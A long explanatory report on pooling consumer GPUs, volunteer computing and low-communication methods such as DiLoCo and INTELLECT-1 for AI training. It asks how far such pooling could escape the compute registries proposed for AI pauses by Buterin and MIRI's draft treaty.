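# Pooling consumer GPUs, crypto mining fleets and idle hardware for AI training

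## What a registry of AI clusters covers and what training needs from hardware

Companies train large AI models in data centers, on thousands of specialized chips placed close together and connected by very fast links. Pooled training does the same work on hardware at many sites, often with many owners, over ordinary internet connections. The machines may be gaming computers in people's homes, graphics cards that once mined cryptocurrency, rented servers, or idle data center chips. Volunteers and start-ups have trained language models this way since the early 2020s, at scales well below those of the leading companies.

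Pooling matters to policy because some proposals for a temporary pause on AI would restrict large data centers but not consumer hardware. Governments would keep a registry of computing clusters above a set size. Owners would have to declare these clusters and switch them off during a pause. Any training that continued outside them would be leakage. How much leakage pools could produce depends on the registry's size threshold and on the hardware training requires.

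### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made one such proposal in *d/acc*, a January 2025 essay on speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He was answering critics who thought superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, too soon for defensive technology alone to help. He preferred to regulate AI through legal liability for harm. But if he became convinced that something more forceful was needed, he wrote, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. This would buy time, and he thought one year of work at wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

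Registering hardware and verifying its location would be one way to do this. Buterin also described a more elaborate way, in which manufacturers would build a trusted chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not refer to particular devices, so the bodies could not authorize one machine without authorizing all the others. This mattered to Buterin because he considered militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

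Consumer hardware would need no signatures. His reasons were partly political, as he wanted to avoid "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops" and harsh measures against small countries that refused to take part. He also thought full coverage was unnecessary. The quality of AI systems depends heavily on available compute, so he thought a tenfold to hundredfold cut could be decisive even if some hardware kept running. He also saw the nuisance of a weekly check-in as an advantage, because it would make people resist any extension of the scheme to their own machines.

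The target therefore allows some leakage, because between 1 and 10% of the world's compute would stay on. Buterin gave no threshold for "industrial-scale". He called the scheme a stopgap because he expected laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years.

Buterin raised the idea again in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*, he replied on X that policymakers and engineers should build a "pause button" with the same 90–99% range instead of slowing AI immediately. The Israeli news site Srugim, in *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, described a version with triggers that governments would agree on in advance, including a global pandemic, a jump in unemployment from automation, and signs that people were losing control of the technology.

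Buterin's much-discussed post of March 2026 was on a different subject, the political campaigning of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which he had once donated. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that he distanced himself from this campaigning and warned that large, well-funded campaigns can end in solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". A similar worry lies behind his exemption for laptops. By November 2026 he had moved some way toward supporting an immediate slowdown. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes him calling a slowdown in the growth of computing "quite net good".

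### Where a registry draws its line

Rules of this kind often use two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required reports on both large training runs and large computing clusters, but it did not pause any training. Developers had to tell the government about any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Owners had to report a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It also would have changed the definition of a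 cluster, keeping the 10^20 threshold but raising the networking figure to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the single data center requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

Nvidia's H100, a data center chip that has become a common yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training. The 2023 threshold for clusters was thus about 100,000 H100s. It also contained a condition that matters more here than the number does. Home computers do not share data center networking, so a pool of them would have fallen outside the definition at any size. (The separate duty to report very large models would still have bound whoever ran the pool.)

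The strictest detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. To make this enforceable, the coalition would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, whatever chips supply it. A later version of the draft also counts memory. The limit is roughly one six-thousandth of the American one, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

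Chips in a training run typically achieve about 40% of their rated speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years for 10^24. An owner who stays just under the chip limit could therefore break the monitoring rule within a month, but could not get near the prohibited scale in any useful time without combining hardware from several places.

Scher and colleagues leave out consumer computers for reasons similar to Buterin's but draw a harsher conclusion. They estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. The minimum size of cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same pace, until ordinary consumer machines became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and they think it would be wrong to do so. They therefore propose restricting research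 on AI algorithms so that the threshold can stay where it is.

A registry need not count chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who belong to the group, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, also written by members of the group, concedes that a person training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect, but says that going well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

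The number of chips a training run needs determines whether a registry would cover it only if those chips have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that if developers can pool many smaller clusters, inspectors have to monitor those clusters too. They expect such training to work at a cost a determined state would tolerate. For example, if splitting a run across 20 data centers made it 30% more expensive, a government set on breaking an agreement could easily afford it. They base this on what they call a cursory reading of the technical literature, so their expectation is weak evidence and mainly a reason to examine the evidence more closely.

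### What one step of training requires

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model processes a batch of text split into small fragments called tokens and predicts each next token. The training software compares the predictions with the real text and works out, for every parameter, which way a small change would reduce the error. It then applies this set of corrections, called the gradient, to adjust the parameters slightly before the next step. A run may take a hundred thousand steps.

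One chip would need years for this, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and processes different text. The replicas then average their gradients so they all start the next step with identical parameters. Without this averaging, they would become separate models, each trained on only a fraction of the data. Averaging requires the chips to exchange a large amount of data, one number for every parameter in the model.

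Pipeline parallelism splits a model that is too big for one machine across several. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the machine holding the next layers, and corrections travel back along the same path. Traffic grows with the amount of text processed rather than the total number of parameters, but machines must wait for one another, and losing one can stall the rest.

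Training a fairly small model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, at about six operations per parameter per token. This is just over MIRI's threshold for monitoring. The table compares an H100 in a data center with an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card Nvidia released in 2022, on a home connection. The chip figures are Nvidia's specifications, and the times are calculated from them.

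| | H100 in a data center | RTX 4090 at home |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit arithmetic | about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s | about 165 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 24 gigabytes |
| Outgoing link | 400 gigabits per second | 20 megabits per second |
| Time for the whole run on one chip, at 40% of rated speed and ignoring memory | about 1 year | about 6 years |
| Time to send one full gradient | 0.4 seconds | 2.2 hours |

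Compute determines how long the arithmetic takes. The home card is about six times slower at it, but more cards make up for the difference.

Memory limits how large a model a machine can train. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software stores the gradient and some running averages as well as the parameters. The example model therefore needs 160 gigabytes before counting any intermediate results, which is the memory of two H100s or at least seven of the gaming cards. A household with one card cannot hold a replica of even this modest model and would have to hold only part of one.

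Bandwidth, the rate at which a link carries data, limits how often machines can exchange updates. The data center link is 20,000 times faster than a home upload of 20 megabits per second. Seventy of the gaming cards could do the arithmetic for the whole run in about a month, but sending a full gradient at each of 100,000 steps over those home connections would alone take 25 years. The same traffic would take about 11 hours on the data center link. Some homes have gigabit fiber uploads, which would cut the 25 years to about six months, but uploads in the tens of megabits per second are more common.

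So the connections between chips are a bigger obstacle to training on home hardware than the chips themselves. This obstacle may not last, because software can reduce the traffic. In low-communication training, replicas of the model train separately for many steps and then exchange one small, compressed update. Exchanging updates once every hundred steps would cut the 25 years in the example to three months, even without compression. Experiments are needed to measure how much model quality suffers when replicas diverge between exchanges.

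Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, needs less communication between machines. The model makes many attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which machines can do separately as long as they occasionally receive updated parameters.

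### Who owns the pool

Besides the hardware and the links, the relationship between the machines' owners affects what a pool can do and who can see it. The cases fall into three groups based on that relationship.

A public volunteer pool runs on donated computing time. Its organizers publish the software and openly ask for members, so an overseer can see the request and even join. The pool consists of whatever hardware its members own, on household internet connections, and any node (a machine or small group of machines at one site) can drop out when its owner wants to use it for something else, such as a game.

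Organizers of paid pools offer strangers money or, often, cryptocurrency tokens for the use of their hardware. Payment can attract better equipment, such as servers with eight data center chips, from owners who wouldn't donate it. It also gives people a reason to submit fake work, so the organizers need a way to check contributions.

One owner with many small sites, whether a company or a state, has neither problem. Such an owner can buy identical machines, trust all of them and pay for good connections, and has no need to recruit in public. Scher and Thiergart worry about this case. Whether the registry covers such an owner depends little on the exemption for consumer hardware and mainly on whether the registry counts each site separately or adds up everything the owner holds. This case also has the least direct evidence, because published internet training runs have mostly used volunteers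 or paid participants.

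## Volunteer computing: SETI@home, Folding@home and the first volunteer-trained language models

Volunteer computing, in which people lend their home computers to research projects, began in the 1990s and is the oldest form of pooling. In 2020, one project gathered more than a million devices in under three months. This history is good evidence of how many strangers will join a pool and how long they stay, but weaker evidence about AI training, because nearly all the projects chose problems that need very little communication between machines.

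### How volunteer projects divide their work

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home in 1999 to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. *SETI@home* (2025), a paper by the project's developers, describes how volunteers installed a program that fetched jobs from a central server and processed them, with an optional screensaver that displayed the analysis. At first, volunteers had to install a new version whenever the researchers changed their algorithm. In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, a shared platform that updates the software automatically and lets volunteers divide their computers' time among several projects.

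BOINC has to get reliable results from computers that its operators don't own or trust. David Anderson, who led the platform's development at Berkeley, explains how it does this in *BOINC* (2019). Each computer reports its hardware and availability to the server, which picks jobs that the computer should finish before their deadlines. To catch errors and cheating, the server can send the same job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if they agree. If they disagree, it sends out a third copy. Doing this for every job would halve the pool's capacity, so BOINC tracks each computer's results and only occasionally rechecks computers that have been reliable.

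Volunteer computing is cheap for scientists because volunteers pay for the machines and the electricity. Anderson estimated that a large project, supplying about 10^15 FLOP/s, cost its organizers around $100,000 a year. Renting the same computing power from Amazon would have cost $42 million.

### Folding@home's peak in 2020

Folding@home simulates how proteins fold and move. It started in October 2000, and its founders report in *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) that more than 40,000 people contributed 10,000 years of processor time in roughly the first twelve months. Two decades later it had about 30,000 active devices. Then the COVID-19 pandemic began, the project turned to the new virus's proteins, and the number of devices passed a million in less than three months. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues,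 2021), the project's own account of this period, says that many people were attracted by the chance to act when they felt helpless.

Folding@home's organizers had trouble keeping up with the incoming results. In April 2020 the project's director, Greg Bowman, wrote that about six terabytes were arriving every hour. His staff had to put some of their effort into clearing server space instead of setting up new projects, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (2020).

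That month the project announced on Twitter that it had reached about 2.4 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s), in a post that appears in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). The figure usually quoted is 2.43 exaFLOPS, which equals the rated speed of about 2,400 H100s. The project estimated this figure, rather than measuring it, by counting devices and multiplying by an assumed speed for each. The result depends heavily on two choices.

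Estimates of Folding@home's computing power depend partly on how recently a device must have taken part to be counted. AnandTech (2020) noted that the project's website counted every device that had returned work within the previous 50 days, although many of these were not running at the same time. Zimmerman and colleagues instead counted devices that took part during a three-day window. They found about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores at the peak, which gave a total of 1.01 exaFLOPS.

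The total also depends on what counts as one operation. A graphics card can compute an exponential in one operation, while an ordinary processor needs about 20. According to *FLOPS*, Folding@home's page of answers for volunteers, the "x86" count counts each calculation as the number of operations an ordinary processor would have needed. This roughly doubles the total. The website listed both counts, and the headline figures match the larger one.

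| Devices included | x86-equivalent count | Native count |
|---|---|---|
| Returned work within 50 days (website, April 2020) | 2.43 exaFLOPS | about 1.2 exaFLOPS |
| Took part in a three-day window (Zimmerman and colleagues) | 1.01 exaFLOPS | about 0.5 exaFLOPS |

The native figures in the table are calculated from the project's published rates and ratios. They may be too low, because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed that every graphics card was slower than models sold before 2015. Both counts use similar speeds per device, so most of the gap between the rows probably comes from machines that had joined within 50 days but were absent during the three-day count.

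Zimmerman and colleagues do not state the numerical precision of their FLOP/s figures. They credit the GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, with 5 trillion native FLOP/s, which matches its specification for 32-bit arithmetic. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower, so the project's claim to have been faster than the world's top supercomputers compares speeds at different precisions. Newer cards are much faster at the 16-bit arithmetic used in AI training, but many of the cards in use in 2020 would have gained little from using 16-bit arithmetic.

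### What happened to the volunteers

Folding@home is still running. Its *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) describes new work on cancer and Ebola, and a chaotic year of cuts to American research grants, but gives no figures for the project's device count or speed.

The records of Team AnandTech, a group of hardware enthusiasts, give a rough idea of the decline. According to *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026*, a forum thread, 1,481 members were active on the team's busiest day, April 19, 2020. Daily tallies on another forum, under the same title (2026), show about 40 in January 2026, a fall of 97%. One team may not be typical, and its work did not fall as much as its number of active members. The team's best month for points, which Folding@home awards for completed work, was January 2024, probably because the remaining members had much faster graphics cards.

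Volunteer computing had already declined over a longer period before the pandemic. Anderson writes that SETI@home and similar projects attracted about a million volunteers between 1999 and 2001, amid heavy press coverage, and that the number later fell to around 200,000. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own versions of the BOINC program, but none brought a significant lasting increase.

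The number of users or computers registered with a volunteer project can be twenty or even two hundred times the number that are active. When SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020, about 91,000 of its 1.8 million registered users were active. Rosetta@home, a protein project, has registered more than 4.5 million computers over its lifetime and lists about 23,000 as active.

### Why training does not split into work units

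A protein simulation is also a chain of steps. The program calculates the forces on every atom, advances the simulation by a few millionths of a billionth of a second, and repeats. A processor from the early 2000s would have taken decades to simulate one protein for a few millionths of a second.

Folding@home's researchers replaced one long protein simulation with many short ones that start from different shapes of the protein. They combine the results into a statistical map of the shapes and how likely the protein is to move from one to another. Because no short simulation needs another's result, a volunteer's computer contacts the server only at the beginning and end of a work unit, which can take from tens of minutes to a few days. If a computer drops out, another can repeat its unit while the rest continue.

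Some simulations still depend on earlier ones, because the researchers use early results to choose better starting shapes for the next round. For the virus's spike protein, Zimmerman and colleagues ran those rounds on Microsoft's cloud, 22 simulations at a time. Volunteers then ran a much larger set of independent simulations.

Ordinary model training has no equivalent shortcut, because each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. A thousand short training runs from different points would produce a thousand poorly trained models, and there is no simple way to combine them into a well-trained one. A run of 100,000 steps in a month allows about 26 seconds per step, including gradient averaging, far less than the shortest Folding@home work unit. BOINC was a poor fit for this because, as Anderson notes, it had no direct support for sets of jobs that depend on one another or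 for finishing a job as fast as possible.

### The Bengali model of 2021

Earlier volunteer projects in machine learning had mostly avoided training one model across many machines. MLC@Home, for instance, had its members train many small, separate models. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021) introduced DeDLOC, a method for training a single model on whatever machines volunteers brought. The researchers came mainly from the Russian technology company Yandex, the AI company Hugging Face and several universities.

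DeDLOC uses data parallelism with a very large, fixed-size batch of text for each step. Each machine processes examples at its own pace and adds up its gradients, so a fast server contributes more examples than a slow laptop. When the pool has processed enough examples, the machines average their gradients and take one step together. If half the machines leave, the batch takes longer to fill, but the training calculation stays the same. A machine that has missed some steps downloads the current parameters from another member and rejoins.

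Averaging is harder to organize, because one slow connection can delay everyone. DeDLOC assigns each machine to calculate gradients, to average those of others, or to do both. A computer without a graphics card but with a good connection can still be useful for averaging. The software chooses the roles that maximize the number of training steps per second, which is the smaller of two rates:

steps per second = min(S / B, G / P)

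S is the number of examples the pool processes per second, and B is the number in each batch. G is the rate at which the slowest member receives averaged gradient values, and P is the number of parameters, so G / P is the rate at which the pool can complete averaging rounds. The software re-solves this problem about twice a minute as members come and go. In large pools, it also averages in small groups that change each round, so one failed connection affects only one group.

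Diskin and colleagues first tested this on 16 cloud machines with data center chips. Cutting their connections from 25 gigabits per second to between 50 and 200 megabits per second made training about 2.5 times slower. DeDLOC's assignment of roles, together with four extra machines for averaging and eight more training part-time, brought the pool back to 74% of its original speed.

They then recruited 30 Bengali-speaking volunteers and 10 other people to train a language model for Bengali, which has more than 230 million native speakers but had few models of its own. The volunteers named it sahajBERT. It learned by filling in hidden words and was suited to tasks such as sorting news articles rather than conversation.

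The 40 participants used 91 devices, with 15 to 35 active at once for most of the run. The median device contributed about a day and a half of computing. The hardware ranged from older gaming cards to data center chips, partly because the organizers had explained how to use free cloud services. The organizers also added 16 rented cloud chips. Much of this "volunteer" hardware was therefore in data centers, and a pause that shut those data centers down would have removed it.

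Training took eight days and ran 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight V100s, an older Nvidia data center chip. sahajBERT classified news articles with 92.0% accuracy, against 90.1% for XLM-R Large, a multilingual model trained on 500 data center chips. It scored slightly lower at recognizing names, 95.5 against 96.5. sahajBERT has only 17 million parameters, compared with XLM-R's 560 million.

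The model's small size also made the run practical. Its design reuses the same parameters in many layers, so the machines do a lot of computing for each number they exchange. Even so, each volunteer device averaged about 7 gigabytes of traffic an hour, or 15 megabits per second. A model with 10 billion parameters would have nearly 600 times as many values to average at every step. The amount of computing was also small. Eight V100s at full rated speed would perform about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP in the time the comparison run took, roughly an eighth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring. Later volunteer runs have trained much larger models.

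### What would bring volunteers to a training run

Anderson cites estimates that 5 to 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing take part. From this he estimated its potential at hundreds of exaFLOPS, when active volunteers were supplying less than 0.1 exaFLOPS. Most people evidently never hear about it or never get around to joining. Even Folding@home's million devices in 2020 were about one in 2,000 of the world's desktop and laptop computers.

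Folding@home and the Bengali project both offered volunteers a cause they cared about, and Folding@home did so during an emergency, when many people were stuck at home. Some people might help train an AI model during a pause because they opposed the pause or wanted the model, but these projects give little indication of how many, since none asked volunteers to continue something that governments were trying to stop. Volunteers would also need to stay much longer, since Buterin's soft pause would last one to two years and the Bengali run lasted eight days. Activity in that run fell in the last three days, probably because volunteers could see on a public chart that the model had stopped improving.

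Diskin and colleagues called the best way to recruit volunteers an open question. Anderson had suggested paying people in cryptocurrency tokens for their computing, and at least one BOINC-based system already did so. But people who joined for the money might leave once something else paid better.

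## INTELLECT-1: training one model across data centers that rarely communicate

The Bengali volunteers could average their gradients at every step because their model was so small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what the same approach would cost for a large model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, took DeepSeek-V3 as its example. This Chinese model has 671 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes 63 million tokens per step, 32 bits for each number, and a connection of 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI considers typical for home uploads:

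steps = 14.8 trillion / 63 million ≈ 235,000

time per step = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8.3 days

total = 235,000 × 8.3 days ≈ 5,300 years

Epoch AI rounds this to 5,000 years. The calculation multiplies by 2 because each machine sends one gradient and receives one. A connection that can send and receive at the same time would halve the total, and 16-bit numbers would halve it again, but it would still be more than 1,000 years. By the same calculation, a pool that allowed ten minutes for each exchange could train a model of about 600 million parameters, less than half the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

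### How DiLoCo works

The solution is to exchange updates less often. In the basic method, local SGD, each machine takes several training steps alone, and then the machines average their parameters. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model in small steps. Google researchers used local SGD in 2017 to train models on mobile phones without collecting the phones' data. The method had a mixed record on larger problems, and a 2021 study of image recognition found that quality suffered with 16 or more copies of the model, even when they synchronized every eight steps.

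Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made the method work for language models with hundreds of steps between exchanges. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its replica alone for H steps, on its own share of the text, with an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters).
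3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is called a pseudo-gradient, because it plays the part of a gradient but sums up H steps of training.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting parameters.
6. Every site copies the result and begins the next round.

If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round and θᵢ for those of replica i at the end, then with k replicas the update is:

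Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the replicas. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a decaying sum of past updates and so takes larger steps in directions that persist from round to round. For example, if one parameter starts at 2.0 and two replicas move it to 1.6 and 1.8, the average decrease is 0.3 and plain averaging gives 1.7. DiLoCo's step size of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9 give about 1.6 after the first round. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging did clearly worse than Nesterov momentum.

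DiLoCo's replicas start each round with the same weights and are synchronized before those weights diverge much, so they can be combined, unlike models trained from different starting points. Earlier research had found that models with a common starting point can often be averaged without losing what they have learned.

The sites exchange one set of numbers every H steps instead of every step, so communication falls by a factor of H. Each set is no smaller, because a pseudo-gradient also has one number per parameter. With H at 500, the 5,300 years for DeepSeek-V3 would shrink to about 11, and sending 8-bit numbers would bring that below three. Every site would also have to hold the whole model, which at 16 bytes per parameter takes nearly 11 terabytes of memory, or more than 130 H100s. DiLoCo therefore suits sites with at least one powerful server and a good business connection, rather than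 homes.

### The result at 500 steps

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 million to 400 million parameters, using text scraped from the web. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then made eight replicas and trained each for another 64,000 steps. The replicas synchronized every 500 steps (H = 500), or 128 times in total. The table compares this with other ways of training the same model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

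| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Compute and data | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Eight times more text per step, averaging every step | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times more steps | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat standard data parallelism with the same compute and one five-hundredth of the exchanges. In the last row, a single replica that used the same compute for more sequential steps took eight times as long but produced a better model than DiLoCo did. The better result shows that DiLoCo got less out of each operation than it could have.

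Perplexity was only 2.9% higher when replicas synchronized every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. In another test, each replica had a 50% chance of missing any given synchronization and continuing to train alone, and perplexity rose by 2.1%. These results are encouraging for a pool on unreliable connections. But the models were tiny by the standards of 2023, and the researchers measured progress in training steps and did not run the experiment over slow links.

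### INTELLECT-1

In the autumn of 2024, Prime Intellect, a start-up that develops software for pooled training, tried the method on a much larger model over the real internet. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. The training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, an amount that MIRI's draft treaty would monitor but not prohibit.

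Every node was a server with eight H100s. The run began with four nodes and grew to as many as 14, or 112 chips, in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty contributors supplied the nodes. The acknowledgments list several companies, including the model developer Arcee AI, Hugging Face, the cloud provider Hyperbolic and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of the other names are online handles, such as "kiteman" and "@oldmankotaro". The list does not show how much each contributor gave. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, so an individual contributor more likely rented a server than owned one.

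MIRI's draft would let anyone keep two such servers outside a monitored facility, so each server, counted separately, would have fallen below the limit. But these servers were in data centers, and a pause that switched off whole facilities would have stopped any servers in large ones.

Within a node, the eight chips divided the model among themselves and communicated over fast internal links. Between nodes, the software used DiLoCo with 100 steps per round, a number Jaghouar and colleagues call conservative. Those steps took about 38 minutes. How long the nodes then spent synchronizing depended on how far apart they were:

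| Location of nodes | Median time to synchronize | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 minute 43 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 6 minutes 22 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 7 minutes 49 seconds | 83.0% |

Elsewhere, Jaghouar and colleagues report that exchanges in global training took about 10 minutes on average. This average is probably higher than the median because some exchanges took up to twice as long as usual.

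The 83% figure accounts only for time lost to communication. The run reached its 80% mark at about step 74,700, so it must have had around 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes of computing and 8 of synchronizing per hundred steps, that should have taken about 30 days, but it took 42. Other interruptions therefore seem to have taken more time than communication did. For example, the other nodes paused whenever a new node joined, because it first had to download the model and the optimizer's records from one of them, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers had tried letting training continue during the download, but saw small disturbances when the new node joined.

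Departures were easier to handle. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any node that had been silent for six seconds and continued training without it. Once, however, four of 12 nodes disappeared at the same time, which threatened the stability of the run, so the researchers went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 was about as good as a centrally trained model from early 2023 that used similar compute. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored about six points below LLaMA-7B. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model of about the same date and training compute. These comparisons would probably have exposed a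 serious failure of the training method, but they cannot reveal a small loss of quality because each model was trained on different data.

### What each synchronization carried

A pseudo-gradient for 10 billion parameters takes up 320 gigabits at 32 bits per number. INTELLECT-1's software reduced this to 80 gigabits by rounding each value to one of 256 levels. It added the values at full precision so that rounding errors would not build up as the sum passed from node to node. The nodes exchanged numbers a quarter of the size, and only once every 100 steps, so traffic was 400 times lower than if they had exchanged 32-bit gradients at every step.

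The nodes averaged their pseudo-gradients in a ring. Each divided its numbers into as many pieces as there were nodes. The pieces then traveled around the ring twice, once to collect the sum and once to deliver it to everyone. With n nodes, each one sends:

2 × (n − 1)/n × 80 gigabits

With 14 nodes, each node sent about 149 gigabits, or nearly 19 gigabytes, per synchronization. The whole pool sent about 260 gigabytes each time and synchronized about 930 times.

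Data moves around a ring only as fast as the slowest link allows, so the software kept measuring the connections between nodes and looked for the order that made the slowest link as fast as possible. Jaghouar and colleagues report connections of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. A node needs only about 320 megabits per second to send 149 gigabits in the global median time, so the pool was somewhat slower than its connections should have allowed. Links slowed down without warning, and the private network software that joined the nodes became a bottleneck between continents.

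On a 60-megabit home line, the same exchange would take 41 minutes, longer than the computing that precedes it. Larger sites have a similar problem because they finish their steps sooner and need to synchronize again. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated sites that could complete each step of a 10-billion-parameter model in 0.8 seconds, compared with about 23 seconds for INTELLECT-1's nodes. Even with 100 steps between exchanges, the faster sites needed 1.4 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing, while ordinary data parallelism needed 105 gigabits per second.

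INTELLECT-1's nodes left their connections idle for most of each round and then all used them at once. The same traffic would have needed only 65 megabits per second if it had been spread evenly over the 38 minutes of computing.

### Streaming DiLoCo

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) spread out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizing the fragments in turn. With two fragments and 100 steps per round, the first fragment synchronizes at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between synchronizations, but the connection never has to carry the whole model at once.

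The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. The local version has changed by the time the shared version arrives a few steps later, so the software blends the two. Finally, the replicas send 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Douillard and colleagues saw no sign that this harmed the model.

In simulation, replicas spent 95% of their time computing with connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 to do the same. The required bandwidth stayed roughly constant from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step and leaves more time for sending data. Real models of up to 4 billion parameters, mostly trained with two replicas, reached about the same quality as with ordinary training.

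Using 4-bit numbers and sending updates continuously would cut INTELLECT-1's bandwidth requirement to about 33 megabits per second per node, which many homes have. The connection would no longer be the main obstacle, but few homes have eight H100s. Epoch AI estimates that continuous sending alone would have let Prime Intellect train a model about twice as large with four times the compute. Sending only the most important values in each update would save much more bandwidth, and later runs have done this.

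Training can continue during an exchange for only a limited time, because updates go stale. *Streaming DiLoCo* recommends a delay of no more than five steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of the overlap without the division into fragments. On slow connections, the overlap saved almost no time. It also made training unstable, and two runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 500 and 900 steps. The fragments seem to make the delay safe, so a pool could not simply add overlapping to the original DiLoCo.

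### Failures and mixed chips

In Streaming DiLoCo, every replica still has to wait for the slowest one. This matters little when one company runs a few identical sites, but in a pool of borrowed machines, some will be slow and some will drop out. In April 2026, Google researchers removed the waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

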